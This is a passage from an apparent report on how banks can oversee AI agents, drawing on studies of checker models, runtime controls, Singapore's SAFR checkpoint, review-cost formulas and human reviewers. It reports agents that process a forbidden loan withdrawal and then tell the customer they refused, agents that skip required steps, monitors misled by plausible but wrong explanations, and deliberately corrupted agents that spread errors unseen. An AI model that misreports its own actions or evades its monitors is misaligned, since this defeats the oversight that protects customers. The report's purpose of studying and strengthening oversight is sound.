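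More generally, if *s* is the share of errors that the checker has in common with the agents, the share of wrong results left is 9.6% × (1 − 0.7 × (1 − *s*)). This is 4.6% at *s* = 0.25 and 9.6% at *s* = 1, where the checker catches no errors. More checkers of the same kind would gradually catch the errors they don't share with the agents, but if half the errors are shared, the rate could never fall below 4.8%.

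A bank could easily believe that its checker catches 70% of mistakes when it catches 35%. If staff test the checker on files in which they have planted mistakes, such as swapped digits, they learn how well it finds the mistakes people think of, which may differ from the ones the model makes.

### Why checkers agree too easily

Different language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company had more errors in common, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A bank that buys its checker from a second supplier therefore gets less independence than it might expect.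 When one model graded others, it overrated those less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same one.

Newer models still seem to make the same errors as each other. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions. Whether a document satisfies a bank's policy is a similar question, so a unanimous verdict from a panel of agents would be weaker evidence than it looks.

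According to *VeriHarness* (2026), a checker on the same model can still help because it can concentrate on one claim in a finished piece of work, compare several attempts that disagree, and follow checks that people wrote after earlier failures. But it can miss errors in required claims that it doesn't examine. This suggests that adding the expiry date to the checker's list would be a simple remedy for the expired passport.

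The evidence is less clear on whether a different model makes a better checker. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and scripts. Two reviews by the model that had written the material found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by another developer's model found 56.7%. However, that pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the outside model, so the gain may have come from the outside model's greater skill as a reviewer rather than from using a different model.

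The results in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) are worse. Ten current models reviewed code changes, half of which were wrong. Seven lenient models accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong changes, and the three strict ones rejected 41% to 58% of the correct changes. At these rates, a lenient reviewer in the five-step example would pass at least 74 of the 96 wrong results, and a strict one would send back at least 370 of the 904 correct ones. Code review is a different job from checking a customer's file, and reviewers with different information might perform differently, but a bank should measure how often a checker accepts wrong work and rejects correct work before relying on it.

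The explanation a checker reads can also mislead it. *ReguSim* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested models as monitors of orders in simulated share trading rather than retail banking. Claude Fable accepted more forbidden orders when it also saw the trading agent's explanation, though an explicit instruction to check reduced the error. The explanations could be persuasive but wrong. One noted that the price had risen 15.4%, beyond the 10% daily limit, and then claimed that the order complied with every rule. In Kowalczyk's case, the quality checker should probably reach its own view from her documents before it sees the case writer's recommendation.

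### Three tests on financial tasks

*The Harness Is the Model*, published in November 2026, comes closest to a test of retail banking. A harness is the software around a model that determines what the model sees, which tools it can call and whether anything checks its actions. Huyut (2026), who works at a Turkish bank, built a simulated retail bank with a 40-section manual that paraphrases EU rules on subjects such as credit, payments and data protection. Four open-weight models each handled 156 cases in five harnesses, for a total of 3,120 conversations. A program scored each conversation based on the agents' actions and messages.

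| Harness | How it works | Cases handled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | Software runs the lookups, then the model makes one decision | 90.5% |
| Tool loop | The model chooses its own lookups, with the whole manual in view | 88.8% |
| Policy by search | As the tool loop, but the model must search for the relevant rule | 87.3% |
| Long memory | As the tool loop, plus 80 old entries about the customer | 88.5% |
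| Reviewer | As the tool loop, but the same model approves each action and message | 92.1% |

The averages are close, but some models performed very differently from one harness to another. Of the four, qwen3.8-flash-next was the best with a reviewer, at 93.6%, and the worst when it had to search for the policy, at 82.1%. For deepseek-v4.1-flash, the harness made almost no difference. The evidence that harnesses affect models differently fell just short of the usual statistical standard, so the rankings are a reason for caution rather than an established finding. Still, a bank that tests a model in one harness and runs it in another has not tested the system its customers will use.

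Adding the reviewer cut the share of cases in which the agent broke a rule by only a third, from 9.6% to 6.4%. (The 9.6% in the five-step example is unrelated.) Contrary to Huyut's prediction, the reviewer did not make the agent refuse more requests that it should have granted.

On claims about payments the customer had not authorised, the reviewer raised the share of correct cases from 69% to 88%. On the customer's 14-day right to withdraw from a loan, the share was 66.7% with or without the reviewer. The agents miscounted the days, and the reviewer, which ran on the same model, probably did too. An ordinary program can count days without error, so a bank has no reason to leave the count to the agents or the reviewer. The models were of moderate size and ran with their reasoning switched off. Stronger models may well get the dates right, but a bank would then have to find out which other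 mistakes they share.

*Mechanical Enforcement for LLM Governance* (De la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González, 2026) describes the second test, from Santander's AI laboratory. An older model, Llama 3.1 70B, had to approve, approve with conditions, escalate, defer or decline invented banking cases. In one version, the model had only a written policy to follow. In the other, fixed rules outside the model decided the clear-cut cases, and further software checked the quality of the model's reasons. Each version handled 300 cases under each of four conditions.

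With the written policy alone, 27% of the deferrals were empty, typically saying that the case was complex and needed further review without naming the missing document or what would settle the matter. With the fixed rules, the figure fell to 7%, and accuracy rose from 42% to 91%. The drop in empty deferrals is partly built in, because the rules write their deferrals from templates that earn full marks by design. About 41% of the deferrals that the model still wrote itself were empty. The accuracy gain is probably partly built in too, because the answer key came from rules that used the same risk scores. The 27% is also imprecise because the model deferred few cases under the written policy.

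When the researchers removed information from the cases, as happens when a customer's file arrives incomplete, accuracy with the fixed rules dropped from 91% to 39%, but only 9% of deferrals were empty. With the written policy alone, accuracy fell from 42% to 33% and the share of empty deferrals rose to 45%. De la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González call the first pattern "governance-task decoupling", meaning that the record of a decision can stay good while the decision gets worse. A bank that judged its agents only by the quality of their records would miss the drop in accuracy.

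The third test measured how far an error spreads. In *HARP*, Rahman, Mahfuz and colleagues (2026) built a financial system of seven specialist agents, including ones for risk, fraud and compliance, using GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model. They ran the same request with and without corrupting part of the system, and scored how much each agent's work changed. With one corrupted agent, the total change across the team, including that agent, was about 3.9 times the change in that agent alone. Some of this may be noise, because models word their answers differently from run to run and the score counts wording.

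When information shared by several agents was corrupted, the ratio was only 1.6, partly because more agents counted as the source. But the manipulation succeeded more often, in 71% of attempts compared with 58% when a single agent was corrupted. Uncorrupted agents agreed with one another because they had all read the same wrong information. In over 90% of cases, the problem was not visible in the final answer.

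Rahman and colleagues also tried a guard that compares each agent's answer with the record of its work. It cut a single corrupted agent's success rate from 58% to 25%, but the share of ordinary requests that went through fell from 100% to 67%. A retail bank could hardly accept that many blocked payments. The experiment tested deliberate tampering. An honest misreading may spread less, but the mechanism does not require bad intent.

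### Which failures a reviewer could see

Some failures are obvious to anyone who opens the file, and others leave it looking better than the average correct one.

| Failure | What the case file looks like | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| A tool fails or a case stalls | Incomplete or late | The file itself |
| Agents reach different conclusions | Contradictory, if the file keeps both views | The file itself |
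| An agent defers without a real reason | Polite and vague | A careful reading |
| A misread figure passes down the chain | Consistent from start to finish | The original document |
| The checker shares the agent's mistake | Complete, with a pass from the checker | A separate calculation or source |
| An agent skips a required step | Complete, with the right result | The log, compared with a list of steps |
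| An agent acts and then denies it | A correct refusal | The log of actions |

The last of these, an agent denying what it had just done, happened in 26% of the 287 conversations in Huyut's test in which an agent broke a rule. Typically, the agent processed a withdrawal from a loan after the 14-day deadline, then told the customer that the deadline made this impossible. A supervisor who read the conversation would mark it as correct. The true rate could be lower, because each customer asked a scripted follow-up question that presupposed a refusal, which may have encouraged the denials. Many contact centres check quality by sampling conversations, but they can't find this error that way, however many they sample.

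Skipped steps are even more common. *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 120 customer-service tasks in banking and five other regulated fields. The agents reached the right outcome in 69.3% of 840 runs, but did so while following the required process in only 13.8%. In one banking example, two agents file the same dispute about an unauthorised payment. Only one tells the customer that the bank needs written confirmation and where to send it, as an American rule requires when a bank asks for such confirmation. The two dispute records are identical, but one customer doesn't know to send a letter. The 13.8% comes from a strict test, in which a single missed requirement fails the run, and the researchers wrote the requirements from their own reading of the rules. Only a sixth of the tasks were in banking.

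When agents all make or accept the same error, it tends not to set off the usual triggers for human review, such as a low confidence score or a disagreement between agents. To find a misread payslip that every agent accepted, a reviewer has to rework a random sample of files, including ones that passed every check, from the customer's original documents before reading the agents' conclusions.

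## Which actions need a person's approval, and how many can people review?

A bank uses software to block actions an agent may never take and has staff review some of the actions it may take. Blocking an action costs almost nothing per case, while reviewing one takes staff time. It makes sense to decide what an agent may do before deciding what staff should review, because nobody needs to approve foreign payments by an agent that can't make them.

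### Controls that act while agents run

Unlike tests before launch, which show how an agent handled old cases, runtime controls act when an agent tries to do something in a live case. These controls all depend on knowing which agent is acting, so each agent needs its own identity, with a login that it doesn't share with other agents or with the employee who started it. JPMorgan Chase, in its response to the Financial Stability Board's June draft, adds that a bank may also need to see which person, program or other agent invoked, configured, approved or supervised the agent. For example, if an orchestrator wrongly tells a payment agent to send £500, a log that names only the payment agent would lead investigators to check that agent's instructions instead of the orchestrator's.

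Least privilege means giving an agent only the access that its task needs. The agent that screens Maria Kowalczyk for sanctions needs her name and date of birth but not her balance. The document reader needs even less, and it should have no way to reach the payment system, because the files it handles come from strangers and could contain hidden text written to manipulate a model. The software around the model has to enforce these limits, because a model can fail to follow its instructions. The Financial Stability Board also describes a dynamic version, in which software grants and withdraws access according to circumstances. For example, an agent could see a customer's file only while that customer's case is open.

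One value limit is rarely enough to control what an agent can do with money. Under a limit of £50 per refund, an agent that wrongly refunds £40 to each of 10,000 customers costs the bank £400,000 without breaking the rule. The bank also needs a daily limit on the agent's total refunds, and a limit per customer to stop the agent from splitting one large refund into several small ones.

Dual authorisation requires two separate approvals before an action takes effect. If an agent prepares a payment and a clerk releases it, the bank satisfies maker-checker with only one person involved. For its largest payments, the bank may want two people to approve them, particularly if the clerk relies on the agent's summary.

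The audit log records what each agent proposed, which tools it used, who approved the action and what happened. The agents must not be able to edit it. The log prevents nothing by itself, but without it a bank can't find an agent that processes a request and then tells the customer it refused.

When a kill switch stops one agent in a team, the effect depends on what the other agents do next. If the bank shuts down its sanctions screener and the orchestrator treats the missing answer as "no hits found", the shutdown makes things worse because cases proceed unscreened. The software needs to halt any case with a missing answer. Withdrawing an agent's login is probably the most reliable kill switch because every later request from that agent fails, although payments already in a queue may still go out.

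None of the six controls would have stopped the refusal of Kowalczyk's loan. The lending agents had the right identities and used only permitted tools, and the log would have faithfully recorded an income of £840.

### SAFR, a checkpoint between decision and action

The Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR) framework combines most of these controls in one checkpoint that every proposed action must pass before it takes effect. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) published it as a white paper on 3 July 2026, together with financial and payments companies. PYMNTS's *Your Bank's AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip* names eight of them, including HSBC, JPMorganChase, OCBC and Visa. According to Fintech News Singapore, SAFR is meant for agents that take actions such as initiating payments or approving credit applications, not agents that only make recommendations.

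SAFR is not supervisory guidance. Baker McKenzie (2026) notes that it neither sets regulatory expectations nor anticipates future ones. In October, MAS issued separate guidelines on AI risk management, which it had told parliament in August would cover agents. Charltons Quantum's *Singapore* (2026) still advises firms to expect questions about SAFR in inspections. It bases this reasonable prediction on earlier voluntary MAS frameworks, which came to shape the regulator's supervision.

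Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI* (2026) describes the checkpoint's four components. They work on a structured record called the governance envelope, which contains what the agent intends to do, why, and the supporting evidence. The agent identity component first compares the agent with its entry in a register. The controls repository holds the bank's rules, drawn from law, internal policy, product terms and customers' instructions. The disposition engine checks the action against the relevant rules and returns one of four outcomes. The audit log records every decision and is designed so that any change to an entry leaves a trace.

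An action has one of four outcomes. Deny blocks it, escalate holds it until a person decides, and auto-execute lets it go ahead. Observe also lets it go ahead but flags it for monitoring, so any person who looks at it does so afterwards.

Here are three cases at Kowalczyk's bank, with invented amounts and rules.

| | Small refund | Large payment to a new payee | Declined loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | Refund a £12 fee that the bank charged twice | Send £8,000 to a builder the customer has never paid | Refuse a £5,000 loan and send the letter |
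| Agent identity | Registered, may refund fees | Registered, may prepare payments | Registered, may assess loans |
| Rule in the repository | Refund up to £50 if the account shows a matching fee | A person approves payments above £1,000 to new payees | A lending officer checks every refusal |
| Outcome | Auto-execute | Escalate | Escalate |

Small changes to the refund would produce the other outcomes. If the account shows no duplicate fee, the engine denies the refund. If the refund is £300, the engine escalates it. If this is the customer's third refund in a month, the bank might choose "observe", so the customer gets the money and someone looks at the pattern later.

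The £8,000 payment goes to a payments officer, who sees the envelope. The evidence in it may be consistent even if the payment is fraudulent, because a customer whom a fraudster has deceived will confirm every detail. The officer needs to ring the customer, on a number that has not changed recently, and ask how they found the builder. The bank must also decide what happens if no officer gets to the case that day. The safe default is to let the payment lapse and tell the customer why.

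A bank is most likely to leave the loan out of scope, because a refusal moves no money. SAFR's engine evaluates only actions that the bank has placed in scope, and Fintech News Singapore's examples include approving credit but not declining it. A bank that built its scope around payments would send the refusal letter unchecked. If the officer's check had been in the repository, the engine would have escalated Kowalczyk's refusal. The head of lending could still have removed the rule in March, but the log records which rules the engine applied, so anyone who checked the log for any later refusal could have seen that the rule was missing.

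A more basic weakness is that the agent supplies the envelope's contents. Suppose the bank's rule allows automatic refusals when the repayments would exceed a set share of income. The engine would compare the repayments with the agent's figure of £840 and let the refusal through. To stop it, the repository needs a rule that draws on a source the agent did not write, such as the salary paid into Kowalczyk's account. Charltons Quantum calls this kind of checkpoint the machine-speed equivalent of a four-eyes approval. However, it covers only the checks that a bank can write down as rules, so a person would still be needed to spot that the builder's invoice looks odd.

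According to Fintech News Singapore, banks can connect an agent to SAFR by having it produce the record itself before each action, or by having a gateway intercept the agent's requests to other systems. A gateway suits agents that a bank bought and can't rebuild, but the intercepted request may contain only an amount and an account number, without the reasons a reviewer would want.

The white paper's examples come from payments and treasury operations, wealth management and client engagement. The published summaries don't report how often a checkpoint escalated an action or stopped a mistake, so SAFR is best treated as a sensible design that still lacks results. Tan (2026) reports in *MAS flags risks of using AI agents in digital-asset trading* that MAS has released an open-source version for firms to experiment with, which may produce more evidence. In the next phase, MAS plans a common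 "know your agent" protocol for customers' own agents, which would give a bank information on whom an agent represents and what it may do, according to The Straits Times' *Don’t give AI agents your financial accounts login details*.

### A rule for choosing which cases to review

A bank that adopts SAFR still has to set its own approval thresholds. Wei You Pan, an executive at the database company MongoDB, suggests in The Business Times basing them on customer impact, value at risk, reversibility and uncertainty. Pan would probably send a suspected fraud, a rejected loan or a large transfer to a new counterparty to a person, but not the task of assembling documents within tight permissions. Pan also warns that no single formula shows whether a checkpoint works. A simple formula is still a useful place to start, because a bank has to write down its assumptions to use one.

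Let *p* be the chance that the agent's proposed action is wrong, *L* the loss if a wrong action goes ahead, *c* the share of wrong actions that a reviewer catches, and *r* the cost of one review. Without review, the expected loss per case is *p* × *L*. With review, it falls to *p* × (1 − *c*) × *L*, and the bank pays *r*. Review is therefore worth its cost when

*p* × *c* × *L* > *r*

Suppose agents get 2% of disputed payments wrong and each error costs the bank £400. Reviewers catch 60% of the errors, and each review costs £3, or about six minutes at £30 an hour. Each review then saves an average of 0.02 × 0.6 × £400 = £4.80, for a net gain of £1.80. In 1,000 cases, reviewers would catch 12 of the 20 errors, and the other eight would still cost £3,200.

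On the same figures, review costs more than it saves if the agents' error rate falls below 1.25%, the loss per error falls below £250, or reviewers catch fewer than 37.5% of errors. Banks can estimate their losses from past complaints, but few will know what share of errors their reviewers catch unless they have measured it.

*L* depends partly on whether the bank can reverse the action. If it can recover a mistaken refund the next day, the loss is the cost of recovering it and perhaps apologizing, which is far less than the refund. If the bank pays a fraudster who empties the account within minutes, the loss is usually the whole amount.

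Reviewers also block some correct actions. If they block 5% of correct actions, and each block costs £50 in delay and extra calls, the average cost is 0.98 × 0.05 × £50 = £2.45 per case. That reduces the benefit from £4.80 to £2.35, which is less than the review costs. Counting only the errors that reviewers catch therefore overstates the benefit of review.

The average error rate can also be a poor guide to which cases need review. Suppose the 2% error rate covers 10,000 cases, of which 9,000 are routine with an error rate of 0.5%, and 1,000 are awkward with an error rate of 15.5%. Reviewing all of them saves £48,000 and costs £30,000. Reviewing only the awkward ones saves £37,200 and costs £3,000, so the net gain almost doubles, from £18,000 to £34,200. The bank must therefore be able to identify awkward cases before it knows which are wrong. A new payee, a photographed document or a recent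 change of address is a better signal than the agent's confidence, which can be high even when the agent has misread something.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula measures an error in money, and in practice usually counts only the bank's loss. When a bank wrongly refuses a loan, it loses some interest, but the customer may have to borrow at a much higher rate. *L* should include the customer's loss, but the formula would still be unfair. The same mistake costs less on a small account than on a large one, so a bank that reviews by value will give its wealthier customers more human attention, even though a £60 error that one customer doesn't notice may cause another to miss a rent payment.

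Reviewing cases one at a time can also miss unfair treatment. If the document reader misreads payslips from a payroll company that mostly serves cleaners and care workers, each refusal looks ordinary on its own. The bank has to compare refusal and error rates between groups of customers to find the problem, whatever approval threshold it sets.

Where the law requires human attention, as with a sanctions match or a European customer's request for a person to reconsider an automated refusal, the bank must provide it regardless of the £3 figure or how rarely the reviewer changes the result. A bank may also keep a checkpoint because it needs someone to be accountable for the decision. Pan accepts this reason if the bank can explain which risk the checkpoint controls.

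Agents' errors also come in batches, so catching the first one may be worth far more than £400 because it can lead the bank to a fault that affects hundreds of similar cases. Fraudsters learn where the thresholds are. If payments to new payees need approval above £1,000, the bank should expect many requests for £990, and a higher error rate among them than it measured before setting the limit.

A bank can first mark the actions that law or policy reserves for a person, apply the formula to the rest, and then review a random sample of the actions that still go through without a person seeing them.

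### The staff that a threshold requires

The threshold for escalating cases helps determine how many reviewers a bank needs. If agents handle 10,000 cases a day and escalate 15%, people must review 1,500. At six minutes each, that takes 150 hours. A reviewer who spends six hours a day on cases, with the rest going to breaks, meetings and training, can review 60, so the bank needs 25 reviewers working each day. If the service runs every day of the year and each person works about 220 days, the bank has to employ about 42.

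The 15% falls within the only published benchmark at hand. In *Where AI agents pay off* (2026), McKinsey expects risk and functional experts to review 10% to 20% of agents' runs in customer onboarding. The bank would need 17 reviewers a day at 10% and 34 at 20%. It would need 167 to review all 10,000 cases, which is why few banks will have people approve every case for long.

These figures assume that work arrives evenly, which it won't. If a supplier's update lowers the document reader's confidence scores and doubles the escalation rate to 30%, the 25 reviewers will have 3,000 cases and three minutes for each. They will probably catch a smaller share of the errors on a day when there are more to catch. If their catch rate falls from 60% to 30%, it will be below the break-even rate in the earlier example.

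A bank can plan for such a day by letting the queue grow, bringing in trained staff from other teams, or switching off the agents' riskier tasks until the queue shrinks. Customers will complain about the delays, but otherwise reviewers would have to handle the extra work by reading less. Managers can watch for this by tracking the median time per review and the length of the queue. If escalations double and the queue stays short, that is a sign that reviewers may be rushing.

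### Checking the cases that nobody escalated

In the example, 8,500 cases a day never reach a person. Reviewers learn nothing about them from the escalated cases, because the bank's triggers select unusual ones. Random sampling addresses this by giving every unescalated case the same chance of selection. Managers shouldn't choose the sample, since they tend to pick files that are complete and easy to find.

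If staff check 300 random cases and find no errors, the agents may still be making some. If the true error rate were 1%, each case would have a 0.99 chance of being correct, and the chance that all 300 were correct would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. The bank can therefore say with about 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. It can't rule out a rate of 0.5%, because a sample of 300 would then have no errors 22% of the time.

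If a bank has 8,500 unescalated cases a day, an error rate just under 1% would mean almost 85 errors a day. Under the statistical rule of three, if reviewers check *n* cases and find no errors, the error rate is probably below 3 divided by *n*. The bank would therefore need to check about 3,000 cases without finding an error to show that the rate is probably below 0.1%.

The calculation also assumes that the people checking the sample find every error. If they find only 60%, 300 cases with no errors found show only that the error rate is below about 1.7%. That is a good reason to have them work from the original documents, although this takes longer. At 15 minutes a case, 300 cases take 75 hours, half the time needed for all the day's escalations. Most banks would spread the work over several weeks, but a model update halfway through would leave them with smaller samples of two different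 systems.

A sample with few errors overall can miss a high error rate in a small group. If 2% of customers have payslips in a foreign language, a sample of 300 will include about six of them. Even if the agents got 10% of those cases wrong, there would be more than a 50% chance that all six were correct. The bank can draw a separate, larger sample from groups where errors are likely or especially harmful, and keep those results separate from the overall error rate.

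### What oversight costs

Pan's argument for selective review relies on McKinsey's figure that human oversight makes up 70% to 75% of a banking service agent's variable run costs. The original article is less definite. It states that tokens, the units of text by which suppliers charge for a model's use, "frequently" represent 20% to 25% of these costs, but it names no bank, sample size or method. It also contrasts such agents with coding agents, for which token costs are significant.

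The 70% figure covers only variable costs. McKinsey counts cloud infrastructure and the data scientists who maintain the agent separately, as fixed costs. At a low volume of cases, these could easily exceed the cost of reviewers, so the figure doesn't mean that reviewers account for 70% of an agent's total cost.

McKinsey's proportions look plausible in the staffing example, where 1,500 reviews a day at £3 each cost £4,500. If those proportions held, the bank would pay roughly £1,200 to £1,600 a day for tokens, or about 12p to 16p a case. Halving the model's price would then save £600 to £800 a day, while reducing escalations from 15% to 12% would save £900. McKinsey therefore advises banks to redesign work so that there are fewer exceptions and reviews are simpler.

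A bank can reduce escalations by fixing the document reader or by raising the threshold at which it escalates a case. The monthly report will show the same saving either way. Only the random sample will show whether the errors have gone or have just stopped reaching a reviewer.

McKinsey also gives an illustrative example in which the full cost of opening an account falls from $50–$150 per customer to $10–$30, with two to four teams of people overseeing five to seven agents. The article doesn't list the "standard benchmarks" the example is based on. If the example is roughly right, banks can afford more oversight than the 70% figure suggests, because a second £3 review of every new account would use only a small part of the saving.

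### Approve widely, or let AI do the watching?

The main argument for having people approve most actions is that a bank launching a new agent doesn't know its error rate, *p*. The formula depends on *p*, and the quickest way to learn it is to have people review many cases. Approval also slows the agents enough that someone may notice a repeated mistake. The Financial Stability Board's draft similarly treats closer oversight of an opaque outside model as something a bank may need only temporarily.

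The argument against universal approval is that people can't carefully review so many cases. If 25 reviewers are a reasonable team, 167 probably aren't, and a bank that requires approval for every case without hiring them will get approvals from people who haven't read the file. Software can check all 10,000 cases, and do so as consistently at any hour. On this view, people should set the limits, investigate alarms, test samples and decide when to stop the agents, which is the human-in-command arrangement. Charltons Quantum sees the control point moving from a person's signature to policy that software enforces as the agent acts.

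An ordinary program that compares a payslip with the salary paid into the account doesn't make the same errors as the agents, but a monitor built on a language model may well do so, which makes a lack of alerts from it weaker evidence that the agents' work is correct. Banks should therefore use fixed rules wherever they can write them, and keep AI monitors for things that are hard to express as a rule, such as a change in the tone of customers' messages.

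The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because a bank can start with broad approval and reduce it action by action. If reviewers approve *n* cases of one kind and find nothing to correct, then by the rule of three the rate at which they would catch errors, *p* × *c*, is probably below 3/*n*. Reviewing every case costs more than it saves when that rate is below *r*/*L*, the cost of a review divided by the cost of an error. The bank therefore needs roughly 3*L*/*r* clean reviews before it reduces approval for that kind of case. With a £3 review, that is 400 cases if an error costs £400 and 4,000 if it costs £4,000.

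This calculation doesn't depend on the reviewers' catch rate, because reviewers who missed errors during the trial would presumably have kept missing them. The bank has therefore shown only that these reviews aren't worth their cost. The agents may still be making mistakes, so the bank has to continue the random checks against original documents. Actions that law or policy reserves for a person stay with a person regardless of the count.

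The count should start again whenever the supplier updates the model, someone edits the agent's instructions, or the agent gets a new tool. When Pan asked an executive of a global bank whether software could adjust a mandate on the spot, the executive called it a difficult question that needed more analysis. Tightening a mandate is easier, because software can switch an action from auto-execute back to escalate as soon as it detects a new model version, provided the bank has enough reviewers for the extra cases. Loosening it again requires judging the evidence, and the agent owner should have to sign for it.

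## Do human reviewers catch the errors?

Human reviewers catch some of an AI's errors, but they also overturn some of its correct decisions. The published experiments don't show which effect would be greater for a bank employee reviewing a queue of agents' cases. Most of them test models that predict something, such as whether a borrower will repay, and few test agents that also collect the evidence and write up the case.

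When people say that review works, they may mean that the reviewer notices errors, that the reviewer's overrides improve decisions, or that the reviewer and the AI together do better than the AI alone. A reviewer can notice errors and still make the results worse. Suppose agents decide 1,000 refund claims and get 20 of them wrong, and three reviewers each check all 1,000.

| Reviewer | Wrong decisions corrected | Correct decisions overturned | Wrong decisions at the end |
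|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 of 20 | 0 of 980 | 20 |
| Overrides selectively | 12 of 20 | 5 of 980 | 13 |
| Distrusts the agents | 16 of 20 | 49 of 980 | 53 |

The distrustful reviewer catches the most errors but leaves the bank with more than twice as many wrong decisions as it would have without review, because only 16 of the 65 overrides were right. A reviewer who corrects 12 errors cancels that benefit by overturning 12 correct decisions, or about 1.2% of them. This count gives every error equal weight. A bank might reasonably delay four honest payments to stop one to a fraudster, but it would have to know it was making that trade.

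### How review goes wrong

Automation bias can make a reviewer miss an error because the agent did not flag it, or follow a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it. If a lending officer had checked Maria Kowalczyk's refusal, the officer might have accepted the £840 income without opening the payslip, or opened it, seen £2,840, and assumed the agent had a reason for the lower figure.

Reviewers can become less careful as AI gets more accurate, because their checks so rarely find an error. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* makes this argument in a formal model and reports an experiment in which 181 professional recruiters reviewed 44 CVs with AI help. Recruiters who trusted a high-performing AI too much did the screening less well. This evidence comes from hiring, but someone checking banking agents that are right 98 times in 100 has the same incentive to check less carefully.

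A reviewer who has three minutes per case and a target to meet may rubber-stamp files despite privately doubting the machine's work. Training them to recognise automation bias won't help much, because the problem is the workload.

Alert fatigue, in which people stop reacting to warnings because most are false, is an old problem in financial crime. *Hybrid Quantum Algorithms for Trade Surveillance Analytics* (2026) reports industry estimates that more than 95% of AML and trading alerts are false alarms. At that rate, an analyst who closed every alert unread would be right more than 95% of the time. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) cites an industry estimate that false alarms take up about 27% of financial-crime teams' working hours.

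The opposite fault is algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when following it would give better results. It is easy to mistake for diligence, because a reviewer with this bias writes objections, asks for more documents and appears attentive.

### Lenders and recruiters who got AI advice

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran the largest of these experiments on how professionals make decisions with AI advice. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany, about half from banking and half from human resources.

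The researchers first had 528 members of the public act as applicants. For the lending task, each applicant received 100 units of experimental money, which grew to 300, and then decided how much to send back to the lender. The researchers trained models to predict who would repay well. A "generic" version included gender and nationality among its inputs, and a "fair" version left them out.

Each professional then made 12 choices between two applicants and earned money according to how one of the chosen applicants had behaved. One group decided alone, one saw the fair AI's grades, and one saw the generic AI's grades. The researchers told the last group that relying on its AI might lead them to discriminate.

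The professionals mostly relied on their own judgment. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most of them would have earned significantly more by always following the AI. Instead, the groups with AI earned no more than the group without it.

The AI's advice still influenced the professionals. Those who decided alone favoured women. That preference disappeared with the fair AI and became a preference for men with the generic AI. Professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one, so the warning about discrimination gave little protection. The fair AI did not reduce nationality bias.

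Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that their participants showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. The finding that people can ignore most of an AI's advice and still absorb its bias may be more useful to a bank. A manager who saw reviewers disagreeing with the AI nearly half the time would probably have thought they were judging independently.

The task differs from a bank's review queue in ways that could change the result. The professionals compared two applicants on six characteristics and had no documents to check, so they could not discover that the AI had a fact wrong. They also had to make a choice in every case, whereas a reviewer of agents' cases usually faces a finished proposal and an "approve" button, which probably makes agreement more likely.

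In follow-up interviews, 13 participants described why overriding the AI is difficult at work. When their view of fairness conflicted with their company's interests, they put the company first. They wanted clearer guidance on when to override, and complained that nobody told them whether their decisions, or the AI's, had turned out well.

### Can a person improve an AI's credit decision?

A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone covered 106 experiments in which people worked with AI. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. The losses were mainly in decision tasks, while content-creation tasks tended to show gains. The combination did well when people alone beat the AI, and badly when the AI alone beat people.

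It therefore matters whether underwriters or automated systems are better at lending. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2021), in *Rise of the Machines*, studied a large American car lender that randomly assigned each loan application to its underwriters or an automated system. About two million applications led to 140,000 loans. The automated system's loans were 10.2% more profitable, and its borrowers were 6.8% less likely to default, a difference of 1.6 percentage points.

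Part of the gap came from the underwriters' incentives. The lender imposed stricter terms when a loan exceeded 125% of the car's value. Underwriters who wanted to win business favoured risky borrowers just below that limit and gave them lower interest rates. After three years, the machine's loans in that band had a default rate eight percentage points lower than the underwriters' loans. A bank that sets an approval threshold can expect similar behaviour from staff as well as from fraudsters.

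According to the published abstract of *Rise of the Machines*, underwriters and a machine performed about equally on simple, low-risk loans, but the underwriters did much worse as loans became riskier and more complex. This raises doubts about the usual plan of letting agents handle routine cases and sending the hard ones to staff. However, the experiment compared underwriters with a machine, and nobody reviewed the machine's decisions. "Complex" also meant that default was hard to predict from the data, which differs from the difficulty of a strange document or an unclear owner.

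Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, tested whether lenders do better with more room to depart from a model. The 428 lenders were companies that sold goods to business customers on credit and used credit scores and limits from an outside platform. A random half got a slider to raise or lower a customer's credit limit within a set range, and were told to use their expertise and private information. The others kept the platform as it was.

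Lenders with the slider departed from the model by an extra 18%. The share of their customers' balances that fell overdue the next month dropped by 13% more than in the other group. The benefit was concentrated in private companies with no social media accounts, about which the model had little information. Where several lenders competed for the same customer, the slider made payment worse but total orders rose, so lenders may have accepted the risk to win sales.

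The results cover two months of trade credit, which carries no interest. Both groups could depart from the model to some degree, so the experiment compares more discretion with less. Costello sits on the platform's advisory board.

A lending company in China is a closer parallel to a bank that has an officer review the result of an automated process. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, examined 18,490 small-business loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. An AI recommended whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. The officer then interviewed the applicant online for about half an hour, made the final decision and wrote down the reasons.

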